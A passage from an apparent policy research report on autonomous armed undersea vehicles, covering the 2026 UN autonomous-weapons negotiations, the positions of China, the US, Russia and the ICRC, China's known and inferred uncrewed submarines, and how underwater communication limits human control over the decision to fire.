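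Turkey gave the most permissive answer, saying that paragraph 36(d) does not rule out autonomous functions, such as navigation and self-protection, within "mission parameters previously authorized by a human being". It also said the references to control and human judgment set no new legal standard and do not require constant, direct human control of a weapon "at every phase of its use".

On this reading, the ten-day patrol in the strait could satisfy paragraph 36(d), because a human authorized the area, the dates and the type of target, and the vehicle kept to them. Turkey's two examples are modest, since few people would object to a vehicle steering around a rock by itself. But Turkey's general wording could also cover an attack, and self-protection might mean firing on a submarine that is following the vehicle. The reading also sets no limit on how broad or old the authorization may be,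 so an order to attack all enemy warships in the East China Sea for ninety days would also count as mission parameters.

China's test for acceptable weapons is stricter than paragraph 36(d) as Turkey reads it, because China requires that people be able to suspend a weapon after they have authorized its use. A Chinese diplomat could accept Turkey's reading, but a vehicle that met only that standard would still fail China's own test.

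It is unclear how much weight Turkey's statement deserves. The chair agreed to put it on record and no other delegation asked to speak, but their silence does not mean they agreed. Turkey spoke a few hours before the end, about the paragraphs as they then stood. It also had its own reasons for caution, because it is not a party to Additional Protocol I and opposes using the group's work as the basis for a treaty. China is a party to the Protocol, so it has weaker grounds than Turkey for arguing that the report's references to legal reviews and precautions do not apply to it.

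### The deletions of 4 September

The adopted text is weaker than the one delegations had that morning. During the last day, Le Poidevin (2026) reported for Reuters in *Opposition by US and Russia raises doubts over autonomous weapons talks outcome* that US and Russian opposition had made agreement uncertain. NV's *U.S. and Russia remove ethical safeguards from draft U.N. agreement* (2026) gives a detailed account of a Washington Post report of 26 September, which was based on documents and three people familiar with the talks. The Post reported that American and Russian diplomats then worked on the text for about 15 hours in a closed session with the cameras off. Each side had about ten lawyers, and smaller delegations struggled to follow the changes.

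According to the Post, the two countries removed:

- language requiring the weapons to work in a "predictable" and "reliable" manner
- a provision on taking ethical considerations into account
- a requirement that humans review the military targets an AI system has identified before an attack.

The requirement for human review was probably the most important one for undersea vehicles. A navy could hardly have met it with a vehicle that finds a ship while out of contact, unless the vehicle came up to report the ship and wait for an answer. With the requirement gone, the text is much easier to reconcile with permission given before launch.

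The UN text has also dropped the words "predictable" and "reliable". This matters because if nobody can correct a vehicle during its mission, the commander's control consists almost entirely of knowing in advance how it will behave. The text still requires that people can understand a weapon's likely effects, which partly covers this, but knowing that a sonar classifier makes many mistakes in shallow water doesn't make it reliable. China's test for acceptable weapons includes the word "reliable", so on this point too it is now stricter than the UN text.

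According to Human Rights Watch, the text also lost its references to explainability, traceability, design and development, and its scope narrowed from international law in general to international humanitarian law. Traceability would be especially useful at sea. If an uncrewed vehicle sinks the wrong ship with no witnesses, its record of what the sonar detected and which rule the software applied may be the only evidence of why it did so.

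Some provisions were removed before the last day. The United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026) records that the chair himself removed one paragraph on 3 September. Austria regretted the removal and said the paragraph dealt with manufacture and other matters. The chair explained that some delegations would not accept "shall" because it sounded like a treaty, while "should" might weaken obligations that states already had.

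The US State Department, the Russian Foreign Ministry and the UN did not respond to the Post's requests for comment, according to IANS's *US, Russia weaken UN killer-AI safeguards* (2026). The Post's sources were anonymous, but its account fits public statements. Austria told the preparatory meeting that "a few delegations" had brought changes at the last minute, some of them fundamental, and Human Rights Watch named Russia and the United States. The deletions make it harder to argue that all the major military powers accept human review of each target as the standard. They do not legalize anything, because the report is not binding and the duty to verify targets exists without it.

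### The Red Cross, American and Russian positions

In August, the ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) called the July draft a sufficient basis for negotiations but asked for two additions. One would prohibit autonomous weapons that are triggered by a person's presence or whose target profile represents people. The other would restore a rule from earlier drafts that limited all autonomous weapons to targets that are military objectives by nature. Neither appears in the chair's summary of what the group adopted.

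These rules would affect undersea vehicles less than one might expect, and the frigate hunter could satisfy both additions. A frigate is a military objective by nature, and a vehicle that responds to the sound of the frigate's engines is not reacting to a person, even though people will die if it sinks the ship. A harbour-defence vehicle that attacked anything that sounded like a diver could not satisfy both, nor could a vehicle that hunted requisitioned ferries.

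The ICRC considered the existing parts of the July draft just as important. It wanted to keep a prohibition on using these weapons where their effects "cannot be anticipated and limited" as the law requires. It also described predictability and reliability as essential to meaningful human control. The 4 September deletions removed the explicit references to both.

The United States regulates its autonomous weapons through the Defense Department's 2023 Directive 3000.09, which requires "appropriate levels" of human judgment over the use of force. The word "appropriate" gives commanders wide discretion, and the judgment can come before launch. A weapon must also complete its attacks within a period and an area consistent with its commander's and operator's intentions. If it cannot, it must stop the attack or get further input from the operator.

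The directive sets no maximum number of hours or miles, so it allows a ten-day patrol if the commander intended ten days. An undersea vehicle could follow the rule by itself, by locking its torpedoes on the eleventh day or when it drifts out of its area. China's suspension test, by contrast, requires that a person be able to intervene on the fourth day for a reason nobody foresaw.

The directive may soon change, because President Trump signed a memorandum in June 2026 ordering the Defense Department to update it within 90 days. The government had not published a new version by late September. *美俄被曝在联合国管控AI武器谈判中弱化安全条款* (Tan, 2026), a Xinhua report on the Post's story, adds that several of the directive's provisions resemble those deleted in Geneva. The United States thus opposed putting some of its own requirements into an international text. A plausible reason is that a government can rewrite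 its own directive whenever it likes, whereas wording in a UN report may end up in a treaty.

Al-Monitor (2026) reports that Russia and the United States, among others, oppose a binding instrument on autonomous weapons because they consider existing law sufficient. At the preparatory meeting, Russia said it saw no convincing arguments for additional restrictions or prohibitions and argued that these weapons could reduce harm in war. It called human control an important part of complying with the law but wanted states to decide its "specific forms and methods".

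Russia is right that the laws of war already apply to every weapon, but those laws do not specify how recent a commander's information must be or whether a vehicle must be able to receive an order to stop. Austria warned the same meeting that a "myriad of national approaches" could undermine the law. That objection is fair because two navies could send identical vehicles on the same mission and sincerely call different practices human control.

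Like Russia, China would let countries choose their own measures for weapons outside its proposed ban, so its position on these weapons is closer to Russia's than its support for a treaty suggests. The main difference is that China has described what an acceptable weapon should be like.

### The mandate for 2027 and 2028

Many states supported a treaty when the Review Conference met in November. Human Rights Watch counted 76 in favour of negotiations, including 70 of the Convention's 128 parties. At the conference, a majority backed a proposal for a binding protocol by 2028, and about a dozen states wanted to finish within a year.

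Supporters of a treaty got much less than they wanted. Løvold describes how they made concessions during the last night, first accepting an instrument with both binding and non-binding provisions, "with the presumption of a protocol", and then dropping the presumption. They were left with a mandate to "elaborate" an instrument by 2028, with its legal force undecided.

The instrument need not use paragraph 25. The group had recommended that the conference endorse its text "without prejudice to the result of future discussions", so states can reopen the definition. But a treaty could contain both paragraph 25 and China's list, because the paragraph describes all the weapons under discussion, while China's five characteristics identify the few it would ban. Switzerland described the draft of 3 September similarly, as prohibiting some systems and regulating others. The dispute would then be about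 the weapons that paragraph 25 covers and China's list does not, which include most of the armed undersea vehicles that a navy would want to build.

The table shows how each position applies to two imaginary vehicles that China's ban would not cover. Both are out of contact for long periods, but crews ashore can recall them when they surface, and their software does not learn.

| Position | Vehicle that picks out and attacks enemy frigates | Vehicle that attacks anything that sounds like a diver |
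|---|---|---|
| China's proposed ban | Not covered | Not covered |
| China's test for acceptable weapons | Fails, nobody can suspend it while it is out of contact | Fails for the same reason, and probably on distinction |
| UN report, paragraph 25 | Covered, and lawful use requires human control and judgment | Covered, with restrictions if it cannot comply with the laws of war |
| ICRC proposals | Covered, and allowed only within limits | Covered and prohibited |
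| US Directive 3000.09 | Covered as an autonomous weapon | Covered as an autonomous weapon |
| Russia | No new rule, existing law applies | No new rule, existing law applies |

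## China's armed undersea vehicles: what is known and what is inferred

China has made very few official statements about weapons on its undersea vehicles. The clearest came at a military parade in Beijing on 3 September 2025, when the official commentary described one vehicle, the AJX002, as an uncrewed minelaying system. For the other vehicles, the evidence is mostly sales material from arms fairs and analysts' estimates based on photographs and satellite images.

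Sales material shows what a company offers foreign customers, but the Chinese navy may have bought something different or nothing at all. A photograph can show the length of a hull or a sonar array along its side, but not whether there is a torpedo inside. Much of the image analysis comes from one person, H I Sutton, who writes for Naval News and runs the website Covert Shores. *Uncrewed and Undersea* (Sullivan, 2026) compiles figures for most of the vehicles but often cites Sutton, so agreement between the two is not independent confirmation.

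### The vehicles on parade

The HSU-001 was the first large undersea vehicle that China showed in public, at a parade in 2019. It is about 5 metres long and 1.5 metres wide, and China has not published its range or speed. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, noted in 2021 that it had side-scanning sonar and a magnetic detector for finding submarines, but no visible mine rails or other weapons. Sullivan reports that Chinese analysts speculate that it could carry torpedoes or mines on the outside of its hull. Without a weapon, it would fall outside China's definition of an autonomous weapon.

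Covert Shores' *China Is About To Go Public On Its Massive XLUUV Programme* estimates that the AJX002 is 18 to 20 metres long, based on photographs of a parade rehearsal in which a tank transporter of known size was towing it. The US Navy classifies uncrewed undersea vehicles by diameter, and the AJX002, at a little over a metre, is too thin to count as an XLUUV (extra-large uncrewed undersea vehicle), although analysts still use the term for it.

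The AJX002's range is also an estimate. Naval News' *China's New Giant Underwater Drone Increases Naval Mine Threat Around Taiwan* suggests about 1,000 nautical miles (roughly 1,800 kilometres), and possibly much more, assuming lithium batteries fill half the hull. As a check, it compares the AJX002 with a Norwegian vehicle of similar diameter and half the length that can travel 1,200 nautical miles. There is no official speed, but at 5 knots, a plausible cruising speed for such a vehicle, 1,000 nautical miles would take more than eight days.

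Before the parade, analysts differed widely on the AJX002's purpose. Covert Shores thought it might be a mine that travels to its own position, and noted that its front section could hold a heavyweight torpedo or a cruise missile. Janes' *Chinese military parade highlights rapid progress towards modernisation* (2025), dated the day before the parade, called its exact mission unclear and listed reconnaissance, minelaying, anti-submarine warfare and perhaps strikes. The official commentary then identified it as a minelayer and mentioned "covert emplacement for blockade" as a feature of the uncrewed vessels on display.

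Minelaying is officially stated, but torpedo attack by the AJX002 is a fairly weak inference. According to Naval News, the vehicle has a small sonar in its nose for avoiding obstacles but no visible sensors for finding an enemy ship. Its turning circle is probably hundreds of metres wide. Naval News therefore sees it as a transport, likely carrying a deep-water mine that releases a torpedo or rocket when a target passes. China displayed a possible payload, the AQS003A, but its type is unclear.

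If the AJX002 is a minelayer, it does not select targets itself. It lays mines in the right place, and they select targets later, perhaps after the vehicle has returned to port. Recalling the vehicle would not affect mines it had already laid. Human control over the attack would therefore depend mostly on the mine, which existing treaty rules partly cover.

The HSU100, which appeared at the same parade, looks better equipped to find a target. It has a sonar array along its side, two retractable masts and X-shaped rudders. Sullivan gives its size as about 15 metres by 3, though before the parade Covert Shores had estimated it to be about as long as the AJX002. Its range is unpublished. Sullivan considers it an unarmed reconnaissance vehicle in his text but lists anti-submarine warfare among its missions in a table. Both roles are inferences from its shape and sensors. An unarmed HSU100 could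 still find a submarine and report its position to an armed platform.

The names of all three vehicles appear in Chinese technical literature. *Review of multidisciplinary design optimization and development for large-scale UUVs* (Yan, Zhang and Xu, 2026), a survey by engineers at Harbin Engineering University, describes the HSU001 as medium-sized and the other two as extra-large. It gives detailed performance figures for American and Russian vehicles but none for these three.

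Sullivan counts five AJX002s and three HSU100s at the parade. A hull on a trailer may be a working vehicle, a prototype or a spare, so Sullivan goes too far in calling all eight operational. Covert Shores argues that China has no record of showing fake equipment at parades. That is a good reason to believe the vehicles are real, but it doesn't show that crews are using them at sea.

### Torpedoes in sales material

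The most detailed figures are for the UUV-300, a family of vehicles that the Chinese arms exporter Poly Technologies showed in Malaysia in 2024. According to Sullivan, the UUV-300CB version is 11.5 metres long and 2 metres wide, weighs 50 tonnes and can operate at depths of up to 300 metres. It can travel 450 nautical miles at 5 knots, which takes 90 hours, and its top speed is 12 knots. The weight looks a little high, since a cylinder of that size would displace only about 37 tonnes of seawater. The hull may be taller than it is wide, or one of the figures may be wrong.

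Sullivan writes that the UUV-300 can carry torpedoes and mines. Some versions also appear able to launch missiles at targets on land, though the exporter has not said so. A vehicle of this kind could search for a ship and fire on it during the same mission. But the UUV-300 family is for export, and nothing in these figures indicates that the Chinese navy operates it.

A design shown a year earlier gives more direct evidence of an interest in torpedoes. At the 2023 NAVDEX arms fair in Abu Dhabi, an institute of the China State Shipbuilding Corporation displayed pictures of an extra-large vehicle. Naval News' *China Reveals New Heavily Armed Extra-Large Uncrewed Submarine* identified doors for four torpedo tubes under the bow and what looked like a sonar array along the side, and inferred that the vehicle was for attacking ships or submarines. The design broadly resembles vehicles visible in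 satellite images of China. However, Naval News warns that a picture at an arms fair suggests an export product, so readers should be careful about using it to draw conclusions about the Chinese navy.

Naval News also argues that people cannot realistically control such a vehicle under water, so the decision to fire has to be automatic. This is too strong as a general rule, because a vehicle could find a ship, come up to ask permission and then attack, although this would take time and make it easier to detect. Sonar and torpedo tubes show that a designer wanted the vehicle to find and attack targets, but not whether it would wait for an order before firing.

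### Submarine-sized vehicles and their motherships

China is also testing uncrewed craft about as big as small crewed submarines. Covert Shores' *Chinese Navy (PLAN) Extra-Large & Extra-Extra-Large Underwater Vehicles* reports that at least two, each 45 metres long, are on trial in the South China Sea. Sullivan gives their length as 40 to 42 metres. *全球首艘專用潛航無人載具母艦在中國？* (吳, 2026), a Taiwanese news report on Sutton's work, gives 35 metres for one and 45 for the other, and says they have six to eight times the volume of the American Orca. These lengths are measured from satellite images, so they are approximate.

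The China State Shipbuilding Corporation has advertised a similar craft with a range of 3,000 nautical miles under water and 10,000 on the surface. According to Sullivan, its models could carry torpedoes, mines and smaller drones, but there is little or no sign of weapons on the craft under test. Covert Shores writes only that it expects China to arm its large vehicles with torpedoes sooner than other countries do.

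In September 2026, *China's New Giant Submarine Drone Mothership* (Sutton, 2026) identified a new vessel at a Chinese shipyard as probably the first ship built to deploy uncrewed submarines. It is reportedly about 200 metres long, with a hangar for roughly four of China's existing giant uncrewed submarines and twelve vertical arms that lower a cradle beneath the hull. A month later, *Second Chinese Submarine Drone Mothership Emerges* (Rogoway, 2026) reported a smaller version from another yard, Guangzhou Shipyard International. Until now, the giant submarines have mostly relied on floating docks, which suit trials better than operations.

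A mothership could improve human control slightly, because an officer aboard could authorize the vehicle to fire when it is launched near its patrol area rather than days earlier at a pier in China. It would also let China send these vehicles much farther from home. China's purpose for them is still unclear.

The newest report, Fox and Lion's *China Tests Unique Trimaran Submersible With 16 Missile Tubes* (2026), summarizes Sutton's October analysis of satellite images from Huludao. He thinks the images show an uncrewed submersible with at least 8 missile tubes, and probably 16 to 18. China has not confirmed that the vessel exists. If Sutton is right that it must surface to launch, it could use its radio then, which would make human approval of each launch easier than for a torpedo attack at depth.

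| Vehicle | Approximate size | Range and speed | Possible weapons | Evidence for weapons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HSU-001 | 5 m long, 1.5 m wide | No published figures | Torpedoes or mines outside the hull | Speculation, none visible |
| AJX002 | 18–20 m long, 1–1.5 m in diameter | About 1,000 nautical miles (inferred), speed unknown | Mines, perhaps torpedoes | Mines officially stated, torpedoes inferred |
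| HSU100 | 15–20 m long, 3 m in diameter | No published figures | None identified | Photographs show sensors only |
| UUV-300CB | 11.5 m long, 2 m wide | 450 nautical miles at 5 knots, top speed 12 knots | Torpedoes and mines | Sales material |
| 2023 design | No reliable figures | No reliable figures | Four torpedo tubes | Inferred from sales pictures |
| Giant craft on trial | 35–45 m long, about 5 m wide | Up to 10,000 nautical miles for a similar design on sale | Torpedoes, mines and small drones | Sales material for the similar design |

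### The Harbin trial

In at least one reported test, a Chinese vehicle went through an entire attack without human help. The South China Morning Post's *China reveals secret programme of unmanned drone submarines dating back to 1990s*, published in July 2021, described a paper by Liang Guolong and colleagues at Harbin Engineering University in the university's own journal. The military had funded the project and just declassified part of it.

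In the 2010 test, researchers programmed a vehicle to patrol a fixed route about 10 metres below the surface and placed a decoy elsewhere in the water to imitate the noise of a submarine. When its sonar picked up the sound, the vehicle switched to combat mode. It then circled in a hexagonal pattern and pointed its sonar at different sources of noise, while software filtered out the background and identified the target. The vehicle fired one torpedo without a warhead and hit the decoy. Liang and colleagues called it China's first such simulated attack "with the complete absence of humans in an open environment".

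TWZ's *China Tested An AI-Controlled Submarine-Hunting Underwater Drone A Decade Ago* reports that the journal's website did not list the paper at the time, so nobody could compare it with the newspaper's account. The test's location, in or near the Taiwan Strait, comes from partial coordinates on a map. The journalist David Hambling suggested in Forbes that the torpedo launch may have been entirely simulated, because a university would be unlikely to handle a torpedo in early tests. TWZ finds this less persuasive for Harbin, which has had close ties to the military since its founding in 1953, but agrees that the South China Morning Post has previously reported on extraordinary Chinese weapons that never appeared.

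Even if the account is accurate, the test is weak evidence of whether the vehicle could comply with the rule of distinction. The researchers knew there was a target and had made it sound like a submarine. Neither news report mentions a fishing boat, a friendly submarine or any other vessel that the software had to reject, or gives the number of failed attempts. A single hit on a decoy shows that the steps of an attack can work together, but not how often the vehicle would fire at the wrong target.

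In 2021, CSET judged that target recognition in such vehicles was not robust enough to detect undersea targets reliably, let alone engage them. Chinese research on the subject has continued in the five years since, though much of it is still simulation. *Simulation of Anti-Submarine Warfare Model of Unmanned Undersea Vehicles* (Cao, Shi and colleagues, 2025) models an entire attack on a submarine, but users of the model enter the positions of both sides and the acoustic conditions.

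### Chinese writing on who may order an attack

The most useful Chinese source on firing authority is *Demand and Method Discussions for Intelligent Decisions of Torpedo Attacking* (Ma, Guo and colleagues, 2023), a paper from the Chinese navy's Submarine Academy in Qingdao. It starts from the premise that a vehicle has to make its own torpedo attack decisions, including the choice of attack method, torpedo type, firing position and route to that position. Several of its example missions nevertheless include an order from outside the vehicle.

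In one mission, a group of vehicles waits near an enemy port. Scouts find a submarine and report it to a command vehicle or a headquarters ashore, and the group attacks when either one instructs it to. The vehicles communicate by underwater sound, or rise quietly to communicate by satellite. In another mission, a mother submarine places vehicles along a channel, where they cruise slowly and surface at intervals to fix their position and receive orders. A vehicle that finds a target can attack autonomously on command or guide the submarine's own weapons.

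The command vehicle is also uncrewed, and Ma and colleagues don't specify whether a person must approve its orders. If its software can issue an order to fire on its own, the other vehicles may follow that order without any human having decided on the attack.

Ma and colleagues describe two ways of controlling the weapons. In semi-autonomous mode, the commander is "in the loop" and can intervene in the launch. In autonomous mode, the vehicle launches by itself and the commander is "on the loop" and only monitors. The Chinese word for monitoring, *jiankong*, can also mean supervisory control, so it is unclear whether the commander could stop an attack. Ma and colleagues acknowledge that in both modes people have very limited control over the launch compared with a crew on the spot. They call handing authority to an autonomous weapon a very serious matter.

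Authors at one of China's naval academies also write that underwater communication is too poor for people to adjust a vehicle's approach to its firing position. A commander ashore would therefore often have nothing to monitor. This is the gap in China's "at any time" standard. They propose making the vehicle's decisions accurate and trustworthy, but do not discuss the laws of war or which officer would be responsible.

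Ma and colleagues' choice of torpedo reduces human control further. A crewed submarine can steer some torpedoes through a wire after launch, but they consider this impractical for a UUV with current technology. They recommend torpedoes that home in on sound by themselves, fired in pairs to improve the chance of a hit. But because a vehicle without a crew has less need to protect itself, they favour a deliberate attack over an emergency one. This gives the vehicle more time to identify the target, and it may also move closer before firing, which could make some mistakes less likely.

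Ma and colleagues also propose software that keeps learning during operations and gradually updates its own tactical rules. These updates might not amount to "evolution", one of the five characteristics China lists for unacceptable autonomous weapons, but they would make it harder for a commander to predict before launch what the vehicle will do. This is still a research proposal, and Ma and colleagues think machine reasoning is not yet ready for engineering use.

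*Dominating the Battlefield* (translated 2024), an article by Zhao Xiangang and Su Yanqin in the Chinese navy newspaper *People's Navy*, comes closest to describing pre-launch authorization, in which a commander gives a vehicle permission before it departs to attack later. Zhao and Su write that intelligent uncrewed systems can scout, identify, decide and act "based on operational authority given beforehand", without relying on control from the rear. They present this as an advantage because it removes the delay of waiting for headquarters. The article covers uncrewed forces in general and is meant to educate naval personnel, so it is evidence of how the navy talks about these weapons, not a rule for using them.

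A third paper fits this emphasis on early decisions. In *Research on the Training Mode of Underwater Unmanned Equipment Commanding Talents*, Li, Wang and Shan of the Dalian Naval Academy argue that undersea drones depend more on the ability of commanders, and less on operators, than air and land drones do. That would make sense if most of the important choices come before the vehicle leaves.

Chinese engineers have also raised the question of responsibility. Discussing Russia's nuclear-powered Poseidon, Yan and colleagues write that automatic attack requires stronger technical control and clear assignment of responsibility. They describe Chinese work on autonomy as focused on particular tasks, such as avoiding obstacles, reconnaissance and working in groups. They also warn that decisions by learning algorithms in complex underwater contests may be hard to explain.

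### What China has not disclosed

No public source shows the rules of engagement for any of these vehicles, including which officer may authorize an attack, whether that permission expires, or whether a vehicle must report a target before firing. The Submarine Academy's paper describes possibilities, and the navy may have adopted stricter or looser rules.

The vehicles' software is also secret, so nobody outside the programme can tell whether an HSU100 or one of the giant craft can classify and attack a ship or only record its sound. Outsiders therefore cannot say whether paragraph 25 of the UN report covers these vehicles.

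There is no public evidence that China sends armed vehicles on patrol. The South China Morning Post found no recorded use in battle as of 2021, and the later evidence consists of parades, trials, sales material and ships under construction. Armed patrols may well take place in secret, since submarines are designed largely to avoid detection. Still, the lack of evidence is a reason to doubt confident claims that China already has a fleet of robotic submarine hunters.

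### Armed undersea vehicles in other navies

The best-known Western equivalent is the US Navy's Orca, which Boeing builds. According to Yan and colleagues, it is about 26 metres long with its payload section, carries 8 tonnes and can travel 6,500 nautical miles in about three months at 3 knots. Its top speed is 8 knots, and laying mines is one of its main roles. Sullivan writes that the Navy was due to receive the first Orca by 2020 and five by 2025, but got only one prototype in 2023, with programme costs of about $885 million.

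The United States has also worked on torpedoes that can be launched with no crew nearby. TWZ reported in 2021 on CLAWS, a programme to develop an autonomous undersea weapon that would extend the reach of large UUVs, and on Hammerhead, a mine that can wait for months, then detect a submarine and launch a torpedo at it. Hammerhead raises much the same problem of human control as a mine laid by the AJX002.

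Yan and colleagues write that Australia's Ghost Shark is for surveillance, strikes and attacks on submarines and ships, and that it relies heavily on AI to carry out missions by itself. An unnamed source in dfnc.ru's *First-Ever Russian Torpedo-Carrying UMV Under Development* described a planned Russian craft that would identify an enemy submarine and decide on its own to launch a torpedo. The report is weak evidence of a Russian undersea weapon because it is undated and the craft may operate on the surface, but the source was unusually open about leaving the launch decision to the craft.

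Sullivan argues that China leads in arming uncrewed undersea vehicles because no other navy has publicly confirmed that it has an armed extra-large one in service. The AJX002, a Chinese minelayer, probably justifies the claim if it is really in service. But China, like other navies, has not publicly confirmed that it has an extra-large vehicle armed with torpedoes in service.

American researchers describe the problem of control in similar terms. The Naval Postgraduate School's *Ethical Control of Autonomous Systems* notes that distance from the commander and a long time on station limit what operators can do. Its researchers are trying to express a mission's rules in a form that a vehicle can follow, so that it still complies with its commander's intent when it is out of contact.

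## Why permission to fire may have to be given before launch

When a navy lets a commander authorize an attack days before it happens, the usual justification is an argument about the sea:

1. A submerged vehicle is in contact with people only now and then.
2. Targets come and go faster than that.
3. If the vehicle transmits to ask for permission, the enemy may find it.
4. The navy must therefore let the vehicle decide, on terms that a commander sets in advance.

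Naval News moved almost directly from the first premise to the conclusion that firing has to be automatic. *Underwater arms race puts US naval supremacy at risk* (O'Connor, 2026) quotes Bruce Jones of the Brookings Institution, who says basic physics limits "how far, how fast, and how much you can communicate" with an uncrewed undersea vehicle.

Remarks like these treat four separate limits on communication as one. Delay is the time a message takes to arrive, and data rate is how much data a link can carry each second. Availability is whether a link exists at a given moment, and exposure is the risk that the enemy hears or sees the vehicle using it. Delay matters least for a decision to fire, and exposure probably matters most.

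### Radio, light and sound under water

Seawater conducts electricity, so it absorbs radio waves, and it absorbs high frequencies fastest. At satellite frequencies, a signal loses most of its strength within a few centimetres, so a vehicle needs an antenna above the surface to use a satellite. Lower frequencies reach deeper. Singh and Pal's *Submarine Communications* gives a depth of 8 to 10 metres for very low frequency (VLF) radio and around 100 metres for extremely low frequency (ELF).

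These low frequencies carry very little information. A typical VLF station radiates 500 to 1,000 kilowatts and sends about 200 bits, or 25 characters, per second, according to Gast's *Evolution of VLF and LF Systems* (2019). ELF is far slower. *The Bat, the Whale, and the Secretive ELF*, from the Association of Old Crows, a professional body for electronic warfare, cites estimates for the American system that range from one bit per second to one bit in almost three hours. Navies use ELF mainly to tell a deep submarine to come up and collect a full message.

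Both kinds of radio carry messages only from shore to submarine. VLF waves are 10 to 100 kilometres long, and a submerged submarine cannot transmit them because it would need an impossibly long antenna and too much power, as the electronics magazine Silicon Chip explains. Receiving is much easier, since the shore station supplies the power and the submarine only has to trail a long wire or use a loop antenna. An uncrewed vehicle a few metres down could therefore receive an order such as "attack nothing north of this line", but it could not use the same radio to report that it had just heard a ship there.

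Optical links can carry data quickly underwater, but only to another craft or a seabed station that is very close. *State-of-the-Art Underwater Vehicles and Technologies Enabling Smart Ocean* (2024), a technical survey, reports that the best links reach about 10 million bits per second over 100 metres of clear water.

That leaves sound as the only way for a vehicle to send messages over long distances without putting an antenna or a buoy at the surface. The same survey describes low-frequency acoustic modems that reach tens or even hundreds of kilometres at tens to hundreds of bits per second, although one of its tables lists 10,000 bits per second for 5 to 100 kilometres. Performance depends heavily on conditions. In shallow water, echoes from the surface and the seabed can spread a signal over more than a tenth of a second, according to *Machine Learning for the Internet of Underwater Things*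 (2026), so each part of the message blurs into the next.

### How each limit affects a human decision

Sound travels through seawater at about 1,500 metres per second, five orders of magnitude slower than radio, according to *Underwater Acoustic Channel Library* (2026). If an officer is on a ship 60 kilometres from the vehicle, a message takes 40 seconds to arrive, and a question and its answer take about 80. *Semantic Communication for the Internet of Underwater Things* (2026) lists closed-loop control, in which an operator or computer keeps correcting a machine's movements, among the things such delays complicate. An operator could not steer a vehicle through a close manoeuvre this way. The delay matters less for a yes-or-no decision about a target, because a ship at 15 knots moves only about 600 metres in 80 seconds and its identity does not change.

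Data rate affects what the officer can know. In *Multiband OFDM for Covert Acoustic Communications*, Leus and van Walree (2008) tested quiet acoustic messages at sea, over ranges of up to 52 kilometres, for a European project to link uncrewed vehicles with a distant mother platform. They achieved data rates of 4.2 and 78 bits per second. At the slower rate, in good conditions, a single underwater microphone could recover a message about fifty times weaker than the background noise.

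The table shows how long three messages would take to send at those rates. It assumes 100 bits for an order to hold fire, 1,000 bits for a report with a ship's position, course, speed and probable type, and 3.8 million bits for half a minute of uncompressed sonar sound. The satellite rate is the minimum that the US Navy was planning for submarines in the mid-1990s, according to *Shipboard Communications Equipment*.

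| Message | Covert sound, 4.2 bits/s | Covert sound, 78 bits/s | Ordinary sound, 10,000 bits/s | Satellite, 128,000 bits/s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Order to hold fire | 24 seconds | 1 second | Under 1 second | Under 1 second |
| Contact report | 4 minutes | 13 seconds | Under 1 second | Under 1 second |
| Sonar recording | 11 days | 14 hours | 6 minutes | 30 seconds |

Because a covert link has a low data rate, the officer can receive the software's conclusion but not the sound it was based on. An officer who sees only "frigate, 87% confidence" is unlikely to notice if the software has misidentified the target. The officer's approval is still a useful check, because the officer may have information that the vehicle cannot get, such as the position of a friendly submarine or news that a ceasefire began an hour ago. The officer needs only the target's position and a rough description to use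 that information.

A more serious problem is that contact under water often stops altogether, as Domino Theory, a Taiwan-based news site, reported after the 2025 parade in Beijing. The American naval officers Landreth and Pfau write that an early staffing plan for undersea vehicles copied the one for armed aerial drones, each of which occupies a pilot continuously. They argue that such constant worldwide control will not work under water, where data moves slowly and only over short distances unless a wire connects the vehicle.

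The Royal Navy (2025) reports that in July 2025 operators in Australia controlled Excalibur, a 12-metre British vehicle, while it was submerged in UK waters. The navy did not disclose what kind of link it used, how deep the vehicle was or how long contact lasted. Excalibur probably had some equipment at or near the surface, and no enemy was hunting it. The test shows that people can be in contact with a submerged vehicle on the other side of the world, but it is fairly weak evidence about what would happen in a war.

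In a war, whether a navy uses an available communication link would often depend on the risk of exposing the vehicle. The UN's disarmament research institute, UNIDIR, distinguishes between whether communication is possible and whether it is desirable in *The Weaponization of Increasingly Autonomous Technologies in the Maritime Environment* (2015). Silence keeps a vehicle hidden and gives the enemy fewer chances to jam it or take it over. But it also prevents commanders from updating the mission or checking on the vehicle, which UNIDIR considers crucial for complying with the laws of war. *Task-Oriented Sensing and Covert Transmissions for Collaborative Multi-AUV Systems* (2026) makes a similar point about groups of vehicles, that not every transmission is worthwhile even when a link is available.

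Acoustic messages can reveal a vehicle's presence or position, as Maritime Magazines' *Chirps, Clicks, and Neural Nets* warns, and the listener that matters most is often the closest. If a vehicle sends a message about a warship 2 kilometres away, a signal that is faint at a friendly ship 52 kilometres away might be about a hundred times stronger at the warship. The warship could then hear it above the background noise, unless its own engines drowned it out. *Adaptive AUV Hunting Policy with Covert Communication via Diffusion Model* (2025) simulates a target that measures signal strength to work out whether the vehicles hunting it are communicating.

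Chinese undersea gliders must surface to transmit, which CSET calls a point of vulnerability. Receiving is safer because the vehicle emits nothing, but it may still have to bring an antenna close to the surface.

### A frigate at 15 knots

Suppose a vehicle can detect ships up to 10 kilometres away in every direction. A frigate that passes directly over it at 15 knots stays within detection range for 20 kilometres, or about 43 minutes.

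Delay alone does not rule out a human veto if the vehicle has a working acoustic link to the ship 60 kilometres away. Even at 4.2 bits per second, the report takes 4 minutes to send and the order takes less than half a minute. Adding 80 seconds for the signals to travel both ways and 10 minutes for the officer to think, the answer arrives after about 16 minutes, when the frigate still has 27 minutes left in the circle.

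Suppose the vehicle has no such link and instead comes up briefly every 12 hours. If the frigate's arrival is unrelated to that schedule, the chance that a communication window falls within the 43 minutes is 43 divided by 720, or about 6%. The real chance is lower because most ships do not cross the exact middle of the circle. The average path through it is 15.7 kilometres, which takes 34 minutes and reduces the chance to below 5%. A window in the last few minutes may also come too late to be useful.

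| Time between windows | Windows in ten days | Chance for a ship at 15 knots | Chance for a submarine at 5 knots |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 hours | 20 | 6% | 18% |
| 6 hours | 40 | 12% | 36% |
| 2 hours | 120 | 36% | 100% |
| 40 minutes | 360 | 100% | 100% |

On a 12-hour schedule, the first two premises of the argument hold. But the navy chooses the schedule. A vehicle that came up every 40 minutes would catch every ship that crossed the middle, but it would risk being seen 360 times in ten days instead of 20 and would use a good deal of battery power. The second premise also depends on the target. A slow submarine stays in range for more than two hours, and a ship at anchor may stay for days.

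### Whether the navy has to delegate

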